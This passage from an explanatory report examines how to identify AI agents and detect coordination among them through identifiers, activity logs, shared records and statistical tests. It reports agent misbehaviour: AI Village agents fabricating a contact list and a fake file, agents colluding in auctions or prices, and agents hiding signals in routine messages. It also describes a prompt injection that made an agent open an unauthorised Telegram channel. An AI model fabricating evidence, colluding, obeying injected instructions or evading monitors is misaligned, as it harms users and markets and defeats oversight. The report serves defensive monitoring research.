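Only an identifier bound to the principal lets the shop tell the two cases apart, but the other labels are still useful. A model label points to a possible common cause and lets the shop compare these orders with those of other agents on that model. A deployer label tells the shop whom to contact. An instance label would reveal a single agent operating several accounts and could connect its actions at different shops. Links between instances would expose the reseller if one agent had created the other 499, but not if the reseller had started each one separately.

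The number of principals does not establish whether the agents coordinated. Five hundred real customers could belong to a group that gave all their agents the same instruction, and a single company might openly buy phones for 500 employees. In this example, though, one principal with 500 orders has broken the shop's limit whatever the reason.

Existing labels are less useful than agent identifiers would be. A website can issue an access token to an agent and recognise the agent later, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that the token works only for that service, so it cannot connect an agent's activity at one shop with its activity at another. Network addresses are also unreliable because they can change.

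The lack of a principal label can also harm innocent users. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes an example from Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites. Ezra, a personal assistant, runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices one client guessing passwords through her, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. A website that sees only the deployer of an AI agent has the same problem.

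### Tying an agent to a person or company

Chan and colleagues call the missing step identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or to particular actions. They compare this to a licence plate, which connects a car to its driver through a register. The linked person is not necessarily responsible for everything the agent does, since an employer or manager might share the blame.

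Binding addresses the problem that one operator can obtain as many instance labels as it likes. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person creates many false identities to gain influence or money. The paper cites a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and creating fake accounts to stream them. Perfect labels on 500 instances would not stop a similar scheme. If the shop required a verified person behind every account and allowed each person three accounts, the reseller would need at least 167 people to open 500.

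This makes the scheme harder but not impossible, because people can lend or sell their identities. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that they may hesitate, since the borrower could damage their reputation, but compares the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors. An operator could also open accounts with ten deployers, and if each deployer issued its own code for the operator, the shop would count ten principals. Two companies bidding in a procurement auction may be separate legal entities with the same owner, in which case the monitor needs ownership records as well as identifiers.

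*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) describes a precedent for joining accounts in this way. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information about traders whose transactions exceed a threshold, so that it can combine their accounts at different brokers. It does not need to do this for every small trader.

### Signed requests and delegation records

An identifier has little value if anyone can copy it. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the shop, invent one and attribute it to a trusted deployer, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent.

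Digital signatures address part of this problem. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes a protocol in which a bot's operator creates two matching keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website. The operator's software uses the private key to sign selected parts of each request. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature against it. The check fails if those parts have changed or if the sender used a different private key. If it succeeds, the shop knows which service sent the request, but not which customer the agent is working for.

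A delegation record can supply that information. Suppose Maria wants her assistant to buy a phone for no more than £300. She could give it her password, but then the shop's records would show only that Maria had logged in. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this kind of credential sharing is already common and makes it hard to establish who did what.

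With a delegation record, Maria instead signs in to an identity provider and approves the purchase. The provider issues a signed record that names her account, the agent, the shop, the spending limit and an expiry time. The agent sends this record to the shop with a request it has signed itself. The provider's signature shows that Maria gave permission, and the agent's signature shows that the request came from the agent she approved. If her agent hands the payment to another agent, it attaches a second record that refers to the first and grants no more power than the payment requires. An investigator can follow the records back to Maria.

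*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, describes "dual-identity credentials" that bind an agent to its owner. The agent's own signature matters because many current tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a thief can use a stolen token until it expires. But someone who steals the private key can still use a signed ID. *IDs for AI Systems* advises investigators not to rely on IDs as their only evidence, because an innocent user may be unable to prove that the ID system failed.

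Valid records show that an agent had permission to act, but not that it acted independently. In the road-repair auction described earlier, all three colluding agents could present valid records from their own firms. The identifiers would confirm that there were three bidders, but the monitor would still have to find the pattern in their bids.

### Identifiers need not be public

If every agent carries a permanent label, businesses could use it to track a person across the internet, much as they do with cookies. An agent that handles someone's shopping, travel and medical appointments would reveal a lot about them. The danger is greater for people such as whistleblowers, who may face retaliation if somebody identifies them.

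*Infrastructure for AI Agents* argues that binding an identity to an agent does not require making that identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only under certain conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Attackers could still steal the intermediary's database, or a government could misuse it. The paper acknowledges that identity binding may not be appropriate for every use of agents.

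The shop in the example only needs to see that the same code appears on all 500 orders, without knowing anyone's name. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that websites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act on one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code computed from other data and hard to turn back into that data. With such a label, Ezra's bank could block the password guesser and keep serving the other three clients.

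A monitor can learn more from such codes when they apply more widely. If a customer has the same code at every shop, a regulator can find a reseller who places a few orders at each of a hundred shops, but advertisers can also use the code to track everyone else. Giving each shop a different code for the same customer makes tracking harder, but then only the intermediary can connect the reseller's orders.

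Stronger anonymity can make it impossible to count distinct users. Cloudflare, with support from several browser makers, is developing Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, a website that already has good evidence that a user is human would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser could present to other websites. The design prevents websites from using the tokens to identify or track people. But 500 tokens that nobody can connect might come from 500 people or from one person who collected them all, so the issuer would have to limit how many each person receives.

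### Agents that carry no label

People who intend to do harm have little reason to label their agents, so the proposals rely on websites and other services to give them one. A bank could refuse large payments from unlabelled agents, and a telephone company could require an ID before connecting an agent's calls. *IDs for AI Systems* favours a milder approach in which services limit how often unlabelled agents can make requests instead of blocking them.

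A per-account limit does not cap the total requests from someone with many accounts. If a shop allows each unlabelled account ten requests a minute, someone with 500 accounts can still make 5,000 a minute.

A more serious problem is that the service must know it is dealing with an agent. Agents can mimic a person using an ordinary web page, and the puzzles websites use to screen out bots have become unreliable. NIST observes that businesses may struggle to distinguish consumers' agents from humans, especially when users share their passwords. A shop could demand proof of identity from everyone, but then human customers would lose their anonymity too.

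Refusing unlabelled agents is therefore most practical where customers already expect identity checks, such as in banking, or where a service deals only with agents. Elsewhere, labels will mostly identify agents whose users are willing to label them. Chan et al.'s *Visibility into AI Agents* concedes that voluntary standards may not deter malicious use or make it visible. Voluntary labels could still help with coordination that nobody intended, such as when several well-meaning firms' pricing agents settle on high prices, because those firms have less reason to hide which agents are theirs.

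### What is in use at the end of 2026

Signed web requests have progressed furthest. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, chartered a working group on Web Bot Auth in early 2026. In June, Meunier and Major (2026), of Cloudflare and Google respectively, set out a draft of the protocol in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. The underlying method of signing web messages is already a published specification, but the rules for bots could still change.

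Some companies are using the protocol anyway. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs some of the requests from its Google-Agent service, but advises websites to keep relying mainly on older checks such as network addresses. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, which describes the company's own product, says customers can allow, challenge, delay or block bots with valid signatures. These signatures identify the service behind a request, so the shop in the phone example would count one deployer in both cases.

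Registries of agents are less developed. Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents had passed 800 entries by November 2026, according to Biometric Update. Another draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a standard card on which a bot's operator would publish its identity, purpose, expected request rate and public keys. A shop could not learn from either one which customer had sent a particular agent.

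Businesses have more options for agents they run themselves. NIST points to existing standards such as SPIFFE, which gives running programs their own verifiable identities, and OAuth 2.0, which lets a user or organisation grant limited access. A company can use these to identify its agents and restrict what they do, but they do not make the agents recognisable to outsiders. For consumers, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is looking at credentials that would bind an agent to its user. NIST says this work is in its early phases.

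Broader schemes for identifying the people behind agents remain proposals. In November 2026, Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity announced Trusted Agent Delegation, which would combine different levels of user identification with a record of reputation. They were still forming a working group, and Rijo notes that the coalition planning to take the idea to the IETF had not named its members. Researchers have built prototypes that go further. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) combines a biometric check on the operator with a cryptographic proof of which program is running, so that nobody can secretly swap in a different program.

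Official work on agent identity in the United States has not reached a demonstration. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked in a paper how organisations should identify agents and control what they can access. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses and refers to a planned demonstration project. But in mid-November the centre's own page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described the project as potential and asked whether a demonstration would be useful.

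### The power of issuers

Cloudflare's role in these efforts shows why some people worry about who controls identifiers. It helped write the draft on signed requests, runs a directory of bots and is promoting both PACT and Trusted Agent Delegation. It also hosts AI agents and sells tools that block them. A company in this position could disadvantage agents that do not use its services, even if it never refuses them outright.

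Deployers could gain similar power. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that if useful services accept only agents from approved deployers, people will have to use those deployers, even if those deployers collect a lot of data. Someone who needs an agent in a less widely spoken language might find that no approved deployer offers a good one.

Approval may also mean little. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it.

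One way to limit this power is to require identifiers only for risky activities, such as large payments or access to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Another is to have independent bodies issue them. *Visibility into AI Agents* cites Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that automatically gives websites free security certificates. A similar body could label agents that people run on their own computers, so those people would not need a large deployer's permission. But if identifiers are free and automatic, the reseller can easily get 500 of them. Such a body could vouch for individual agents, but a shop that needs to count customers would still need somebody to check their identities.

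## What must be logged, who holds the logs, and can they be combined?

An identifier helps an investigator only if somebody recorded what the agent did while using it. An activity log is a record of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and messages. Software for building agents often keeps one already. Chan and colleagues propose in *Visibility into AI Agents* that deployers and the services their agents use should keep such logs so that investigators can trace harm to its source. But a log sufficient to explain why one agent failed may be useless for finding coordination, which requires comparable records from many agents, possibly held by competing companies.

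### What a log needs to contain

| Field | Patterns it can help reveal |
|---|---|
| Time | Agents that repeatedly act together, in a fixed order or at a fixed interval |
| Agent identifier | One agent behind several accounts, or a group that keeps meeting |
| Counterpart (the other agent in an exchange) | Contact between agents that should have no dealings, or one agent instructing many |
| Tool | Agents adopting the same unusual method, or opening a new channel |
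| Target (the account, file or contract acted on) | Many agents converging on one victim, or rivals dividing up customers |
| Content, or a summary of it | Shared instructions, repeated wording, or a private convention |
| Reads and writes to shared storage | Agents influencing each other without sending messages |

Some searches don't need every field. In the road-repair auction described earlier, the platform could find the rotation from the times, bidders, contracts and bids, without any of the agents' messages.

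Shared storage is easy to overlook when deciding what to log. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. Agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, and they searched for the contacts for four days although people repeatedly told them there were none. To show how the belief reached an agent that had only seen the file, a log would need to record who created and opened the file as well as what messages were sent.

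A monitor also needs to rule out common causes, and the fields in the table may not be enough for that. Suppose twenty sellers' agents raise their prices at 9:05. If the logs show that all twenty read the same supplier's notice at 9:00, the notice could explain the increases without any contact between the agents. The log should therefore include what each agent read before it acted, its model, and the version of its instructions.

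Chan and colleagues suggest that logs could save space and protect privacy by recording only samples, summaries or actions above a certain level of significance. Each shortcut can hide coordination. A significance threshold would discard small actions that matter only in combination. With sampling, if each of three bidders independently logs one action in ten, all three will have a record of the same auction only once in a thousand auctions. It would be better to choose one auction in ten and keep every bidder's records of it.

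An agent that writes its own summaries can leave out whatever a monitor would want to know. Reid and colleagues recommend making agents attach a readable explanation when they pass work to each other, but warn that the explanation may not match the agent's actual reasoning. Software outside the agent's control can at least record the time, counterpart and target without relying on the agent's account.

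Logs also have to be kept long enough to show the pattern. If the road-repair contracts come up once a month, the rotation takes a year to become obvious. Some cloud companies promise business customers that they will not log their models' inputs and outputs, or will delete the logs quickly. Chan and colleagues reviewed these promises in 2024 and found that Google's policy was to keep these logs for 72 hours. With such short retention, a provider can still check each request for abuse as it arrives, but it cannot compare this month's bids with those from last spring. Logs may also need to be kept after an agent stops running, because a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory and continue the same plan.

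### What each observer can see

| Observer | Agents it sees | What it misses | Is its record independent of the agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Agents from many deployers that use its model through its own service | Agents on other models, and what a tool did after the agent called it | Yes for text entering and leaving the model. It knows tool results only as the deployer's software reports them |
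| Deployer | Its own agents, including their prompts and tool results | Other deployers' agents | Only if the agents cannot alter the log |
| Service an agent calls | Agents from any deployer that send it requests, if it recognises them as agents | Prompts, reasoning and activity elsewhere | Yes |
| Platform hosting many agents | Every participant's posts, bids and messages on the platform | Private prompts and contact elsewhere | Usually, if the platform protects its records |

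The deployer has the most detailed record of each agent but sees the least of the population. An agent can also act through channels that the deployer doesn't log. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Zenity Labs, a security company, used hidden instructions to make an agent open a Telegram connection that its deployer had not set up. The agent then accepted messages from the attacker's bot. The deployer's log might show the agent creating the connection, but it would not include the messages unless the logging software also covered Telegram.

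A model provider sees activity across deployers, so it is well placed to notice many customers' agents following the same odd instruction. But if a user builds one agent from several companies' models, each provider sees only part of that agent's work.

Services and platforms are the best check on a deployer that profits from its agents' collusion, because they record what reached them, whatever the agents or their deployers say about it. Their records also need protection from tampering. According to a security disclosure about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, anyone could edit any existing post without logging in. An investigator could not have been sure that a post there still read as it did when other agents responded to it.

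Some agents have no outside provider, because anybody can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on their own computer. The only complete log is then the owner's, if the owner keeps one. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for customers running very large numbers of agents on rented machines and ask them to show that they monitor those agents. This would not cover people who use their own hardware, and their agents could plan together over an encrypted connection and leave no record with anybody else.

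They would still have to act somewhere, though. A bid must reach the auction platform and an order must reach the shop, so for privately run agents, an investigator may have only the records of services and platforms. Those records show what the agents did but may contain no evidence of how they arranged it.

### Monitoring that companies already do

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider that sells tools for building agents, recommends that customers monitor their agents as a population. Its guidance, *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, distinguishes this from tracing, which reconstructs a single request. Coordination monitoring compares many requests with a baseline that the customer records during normal operation. It measures how often agents message each other, how quickly they respond, how many errors occur between each pair, and which agents are in contact.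 Software raises an alert when these measurements change.

Suppose a planning agent normally sends each of five worker agents about 40 messages an hour. The software might raise an alert if the rate jumped to 400, or if two workers that had never exchanged messages started to. AWS also suggests regular searches for agents that take instructions from an unexpected source or get stuck in loops.

If two agents were already coordinating when the customer collected the baseline, their contact is recorded as normal behavior. Agents could also hide a signal in the wording of routine messages, which would not change the message rate. The method covers only one customer's system, so it cannot compare rival bidders. AWS gives no detection or false positive rates.

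Model providers look for groups of linked customer accounts, much as social media platforms do. The most detailed public example is Anthropic's February 2026 post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

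That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a business customer. Many of the prompts looked harmless. One asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic linked the accounts using evidence similar to what social media platforms use. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Network addresses and technical details attached to the requests helped identify who was behind the campaigns, and in Moonshot's case these details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had sometimes seen the same actors on their own systems. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running.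 When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign's operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

People directed these accounts. According to Anthropic, companies decided what to extract and obtained access through resellers, and nothing suggests that autonomous agents found each other and formed a plan. The case shows that a provider can connect accounts whose individual requests look ordinary, but much of the evidence existed only because the accounts had common operators. If agents belonging to three unrelated road builders colluded, they might share no payment card, network address or staff, and the provider would not have this evidence.

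The accuracy of Anthropic's figures is hard to judge. The post gives no false positive rate, and Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Toner (2026) repeated the totals in testimony to a US Senate committee in April, but described the interactions as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". Resellers also complicate the count. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, so some of the traffic through such accounts may have come from people who just wanted to use Claude.

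### Ways to combine records

The simplest way to combine knowledge is to share threat indicators, such as a suspicious network address or a pattern of prompts. Each company searches its own records for the indicator and keeps the rest private. Anthropic said it was sharing indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were exchanging information about model copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. OpenAI confirmed its part, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, while Google and Anthropic declined to comment.

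Indicators help only when one company already suspects something. Builder A's deployer sees four wins in twelve auctions and has nothing to report, and the same is true of B's and C's.

A trusted third party, such as a regulator, an auditor or the platform itself, can look for patterns that no single company would notice. Reid and colleagues propose that companies whose agents share a marketplace should agree to send it monitoring data as a condition of taking part. If sharing were optional, a colluding firm could gain by withholding its records.

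The third party must be able to combine the records. If A's clock runs ten seconds behind B's, a reply may appear to come before the message that prompted it. Reid and colleagues note that companies may also use the same label, such as "deadline" or "authorised", to mean different things. They recommend a common system of identities and a log that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. In one common design, each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry. If somebody edits an old entry, the code computed from it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

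Each company would also sign the part of the log that covers its own agents. The signature commits the company to that version of events but does not prove that the events happened. A false account may be exposed when it conflicts with another, for example if B's log contains a message from A that is missing from A's log. If both logs omit the message, the joined log will look consistent.

Companies that won't hand over detailed records may be willing to publish totals. Chan and colleagues suggest protecting these with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published figure would be almost as likely with or without any one person's records. If an electricity marketplace reported that 40,000 shopping agents had changed supplier in an hour, an error of ten would not matter, and the figure could still help detect the sudden mass movements that Reid and colleagues fear. But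 a method designed to hide one person's contribution will also tend to hide three colluding bidders. Even exact totals would not expose the road builders, because three honest, equally matched firms would also be expected to win four auctions each.

Companies can also use private matching, which cryptographers call private set intersection, to find the entries two lists share without revealing the others. Suppose two deployers want to know whether suspicious agents at both firms are linked to the same payment cards. They could hash each card number and compare the hashes, but either firm could then hash every plausible card number and recover the other's list.

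Instead, each deployer chooses a secret number. It locks a card number by raising it to the power of the secret and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the prime is 23. The first deployer has card numbers 2 and 3, and its secret is 3. The second has card numbers 2 and 6, and its secret is 5. Each locks its own card numbers and sends the results to the other, which locks them again with its own secret.

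| Owner of the list | Card | After the owner's lock | After both locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deployer | 2 | 2³ leaves 8 | 8⁵ leaves 16 |
| First deployer | 3 | 3³ leaves 4 | 4⁵ leaves 12 |
| Second deployer | 2 | 2⁵ leaves 9 | 9³ leaves 16 |
| Second deployer | 6 | 6⁵ leaves 2 | 2³ leaves 8 |

The locks give the same result in either order, so card 2 becomes 16 on both lists. If the second deployer returns the first deployer's cards in their original order, the first deployer learns that card 2 is on both lists. It also learns that the second deployer has one other card, but not which one. Anyone could break locks this small by trying every possible secret, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

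A dishonest deployer could add guessed card numbers to its list to identify its rival's customers, so the companies need limits on what each may submit. The method also finds only exact matches, so it can reveal a shared card but not that two agents word their messages similarly or that one bids high whenever the other bids low. Other cryptographic methods can calculate such relationships from private records, but they are slower and more complicated.

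Some evidence suggests that competitors will cooperate in this way. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, in which 13 banks shared patterns instead of customer data to improve fraud detection. However, banks benefit from joining because fraud costs them money, while a deployer whose agents earn more by colluding has a reason to stay out.

### Privacy, cost and competition law

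As people delegate more to agents, logs of what agents do will reveal more about their users' lives. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much of their activity passes through a few deployers. Governments or companies could misuse this visibility. The paper recommends collecting more data only where the risk is higher, and limiting the detail and number of records that anyone can see. A researcher might receive totals, while an investigator who wanted a named user's records would have to show a compelling need to an independent adjudicator.

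These limits suit a search for a known suspect better than a search for unknown patterns. Chan and colleagues say that access should be the minimum necessary for a legitimate purpose, but an analyst who doesn't yet know which agents are coordinating can't say which records are necessary. The analyst could search in stages, starting with coded identifiers, times and targets, and asking for names and content only after finding a group that needs explaining. Removing names doesn't fully protect users, because an agent's activity may still reveal who its user is, for example if it books flights from one small town and orders a rare medicine.

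Logs also contain trade secrets, such as a builder's costs or the prompt that makes a pricing agent effective. A technique that Reid and colleagues recommend for preventing leaks could help protect these secrets. The agent works with placeholders such as "customer ID", and separate software inserts the real values only when an authorised recipient needs them. Someone reading the log can then tell that two agents used the same record without seeing what it contained.

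Storing the logs is easier than analyzing them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day. If the basic fields take 200 bytes per action, six months of records come to about 36 gigabytes. With 20,000 bytes of content per action, they come to about 3.6 terabytes, which still fits on one ordinary hard drive. But the agents form 499,500 pairs that could be coordinating, and somebody with the right expertise has to investigate the alerts.

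Competition law makes it difficult for rivals to pool their bids to look for collusion, because they would be exchanging the information they would need to collude. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that in a 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, US officials reassured companies about exchanging technical signs of an attack, as distinct from prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. Indicators of fraudulent accounts seem to be permitted too, but bidding records don't, which is a reason to send them to a regulator or platform that keeps each firm's data from its rivals.

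Companies still disagree about whether they need more protection from antitrust law. The US government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that it had not replaced them after a consultation that closed in May 2026. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security.

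Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Such an exemption might cover information about agents that had escaped their deployers' control, but it would not obviously cover information about pricing agents doing what their deployers wanted. OpenAI's policy chief said the company did not need a waiver for its current safety talks with rivals, and Mondaq reports that current and former antitrust officials were also sceptical. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether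 existing law was enough.

Combining logs would also give whoever held them a great deal of power. A few cloud companies dominate the market, and Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring all their users would amount to monitoring much of society. They suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the records. Leaving each log with its owner and matching records privately would also avoid creating a single store that a thief or a government could seize, but it would rule out some searches that a central store allows.

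### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask the provider for access.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

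Even then, the rules will do little to reveal coordination. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include bidding for road contracts or setting the prices of ordinary goods. The Act also doesn't require companies to use common identifiers or combine their logs. An authority could request logs from several providers and compare them, but it would first need a reason to suspect that their agents were connected.

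Data protection law, however, may limit how long deployers can keep logs. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's logs may count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for instance if the agent can open files that identify people. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it for its purpose. A deployer could more easily justify keeping a year of logs for a defined investigation than keeping them indefinitely in case a pattern emerges.

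Researchers have no general right to see agents' logs. Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request non-public data, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An approved researcher could ask a large social network for data about accounts that agents run there. Deployers would usually hold the prompts and tool calls behind those accounts, and they do not have to answer such requests unless they also run a platform or search engine of that size.

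## Can coordination be detected from behaviour alone?

Once a platform has combined its agents' logs, it has to decide what in them is suspicious. Other firms run most of the agents, so the platform usually can't look inside the models and has to rely on behaviour, meaning what the agents bid, wrote and did, and when. Behavioural methods compare this record with a baseline, which is an estimate of what the same agents would have done if they had acted independently. The calculation is often simple, but choosing the baseline is hard, and a bad choice can make independent agents appear to be colluding.

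### Shuffling the winners of an auction

One way to get a baseline is to shuffle the records. In a permutation test, the investigator chooses a score that measures the suspected pattern and calculates it for the real records. She then rearranges the records in ways that should make no difference if the agents acted independently, and calculates the score again each time. The p-value is the share of arrangements that score at least as high as the real one:

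p = (arrangements that score at least as high as the real one) / (all arrangements)

Suppose the three road builders from the earlier example have won six contracts in the order A, B, C, A, B, C. A suitable score is the number of contracts won by the same firm that won the contract three places earlier. The score is 3, the highest possible. There are 6!/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 orders in which each firm wins twice, and six of them are perfect rotations, so p is 6/90, or 1 in 15. If the rotation continues for twelve contracts, p is 6/34,650, or 1 in 5,775.

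These chances are larger than the earlier ones, which assumed equally matched firms. The permutation test holds each firm's number of wins fixed, so it still works if one firm is cheaper than the others and wins more often.

But it treats every order of winners as equally likely. If contracts keep builders busy, an investigator who knows how long the work takes can count only the orders that the builders' workloads allow.

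| Effect of a win on the builder | Rotations among possible orders, six contracts | Rotations among possible orders, twelve contracts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 90 (1 in 15) | 6 of 34,650 (1 in 5,775) |
| Misses the next auction | 6 of 30 (1 in 5) | 6 of 1,092 (1 in 182) |
| Misses the next two auctions | 6 of 6 (certain) | 6 of 6 (certain) |

The list of winners is the same in every row. Twelve contracts won in rotation could be very strong evidence against independence, moderate evidence, or none, depending on how long a road repair takes. The platform can't tell which from the bids, so it would have to ask about the builders' crews.

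### A false result from real agent logs

*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) shows how easily a baseline can go wrong. Its data come from a small German-language wiki. For about six weeks in mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used the wiki as a message board to pass each other answers to research tasks. The Nightingale Collective investigated and published the edit logs. Murtuza tested whether different agents edited the same page within 24 hours of each other more often than chance would predict.

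The first attempt gave a p-value of about 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of coordination. But the program had discarded every pair of edits by the same agent before shuffling the agents' names. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were by different agents, so shuffling could only lower the count of suspicious pairs. The test would have found coordination in any data. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the number of suspicious pairs equalled the number of pairs examined.

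The corrected test paired edits regardless of who had made them, and covered 606 agents with at least five edits each. Different agents made the two edits in 24,052 of the 27,162 pairs (89%), a significantly lower share than random shuffles produced (p ≈ 0.001). Agents followed their own edits more often than expected by chance, apparently because many of them built up a page over several edits in a row.

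The agents were nevertheless coordinating. About 4,320 edits, nearly a third of the total, contained words the agents used to relay information, such as "relay" and "cohort". A test of who edited which page and when missed this coordination, although it was visible in the text. Murtuza cautions that such a simple test has limited power with so many agents, so its result does not rule out moderate coordination in the timing of edits.

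The choice of pages also mattered. When Murtuza added eight general-purpose pages, including what was probably the wiki's front page, the number of pairs rose from 27,162 to 556,513 and the share of pairs from different agents rose to 95%. Almost every visitor edits such pages, so two agents that edit the same one may be unconnected, like two social media accounts that share the day's biggest story. But excluding these pages misses some of the best-documented communication, which took place on the front page.

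### Measuring how much one agent's behaviour reveals about another's

Counting rotations works only if the investigator suspects a rotation. Mutual information is a more general measure. It says how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is how often x and y occur together, and p(x) × p(y) is how often they would occur together if they were independent. The sum runs over all combinations of x and y. If the two quantities are independent, every logarithm is zero, so the total is zero.

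Suppose builders A and B each bid low in half of all auctions. If they bid independently, exactly one of them would bid low in 50% of auctions. Instead, A alone bids low in 40%, B alone in 40%, both in 10% and neither in 10%. The mutual information between their bids is 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or 0.28 bits. It would be 1 bit if A's bid always revealed B's. The measure picks up any form of dependence, so the investigator doesn't need to know what rule the bidders follow.

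Estimates from small samples tend to be too high. If two unconnected coins are each flipped twice, there is a 1 in 4 chance that both land once on heads and once on tails. The formula then gives 1 bit, the maximum, because each coin's results perfectly predict the other's in those two flips. The problem gets worse with more categories or more agents, since the same records are spread over more possible combinations.

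Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied mutual information to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent picked a whole number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not exchange messages and did not know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so it helps if they settle into different roles. Of the 600 groups, a third had plain instructions, a third gave each agent a persona, and a third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

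One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where Vₜ is the group's error in round t and Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's number was from an equal share of the target. S is positive if the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when added up. This is a mathematical version of a pattern that no single record shows.

Riedl compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data. One mixed up the agents' identities. The other shifted the agents' histories in time relative to each other, which preserved each agent's habits but broke any alignment between agents. To limit the small-sample problem, Riedl sorted the numbers into two categories and added half a count to every possible combination.

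Across all 600 groups, the combined evidence for a group-level pattern was very strong, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. But only about 3.5% of the individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Both results can be right if many groups depart slightly from the baseline. In that case, a researcher can pool hundreds of groups to show that such agents tend to coordinate, but testing a single group gives almost no evidence about whether that group is coordinating.

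Another measure, how well three agents' numbers jointly predicted the group's error, was clearly above its baseline only in the groups instructed to think about others. A prompt can therefore change how closely agents coordinate even if they never exchange messages.

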